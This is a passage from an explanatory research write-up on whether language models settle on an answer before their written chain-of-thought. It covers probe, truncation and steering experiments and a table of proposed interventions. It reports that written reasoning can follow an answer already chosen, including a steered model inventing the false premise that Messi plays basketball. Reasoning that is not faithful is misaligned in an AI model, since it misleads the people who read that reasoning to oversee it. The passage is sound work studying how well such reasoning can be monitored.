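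They then replaced the reasoning with three dots on questions the model had answered correctly. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, at most 20% of the answers changed, so the models mostly had a usable answer before reasoning. The clearest exception was Gemma 2 9B when judging whether statements about sports were plausible. Its probe scored 0.956, yet 52% of the answers changed, which is what one would expect if the probe were forecasting the result of reasoning the model still needed. However, the odd-looking dots may have caused some of the changes, since the same model got 77.8% right when told to answer without reasoning.

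An answer can also be available early without being final. On questions about anachronisms, the probes were nearly perfect (0.988 or higher) and the dots changed few answers, so the models didn't need the text to reach an answer. But when Cox and colleagues supplied reasoning with a mistake in it, every model changed more than half of its answers.

Cox and colleagues also pushed the hidden states along the probe's direction, which flipped more answers than pushes of the same size in random directions. In one case, the model wrote the false premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported the new answer. In other cases, the written premises were true, but the conclusion didn't follow from them. But the push continued through every generated token, including the answer, so it may have directly affected the choice of the last word. The same method had little success in a model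 trained for long reasoning.

Three interventions would separate a settled answer from a forecast more cleanly:

| Intervention | If the answer is already settled | If the reading is only a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model answer without written reasoning | It gives the same answer | It often gives a different one |
| Change the hidden states before the first written word, then stop interfering | The final answer follows the change | New reasoning tends to restore the original answer |
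| Replace the steps of the reasoning, but not the question, with unrelated text | The answer stays the same | The answer often changes |

The second needs a comparison with an equally large change in an unrelated direction, and the third needs a replacement that doesn't state an answer. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) tests navigation models by changing only their written reasoning, for example from "turn left" to "turn right" in the conclusion. If the model then turns right, it may only have copied the last line. Sampling the reasoning many times from the same question wouldn't show whether the answer was settled beforehand, because reasoning that is necessary but reliable also ends on the same answer every time.
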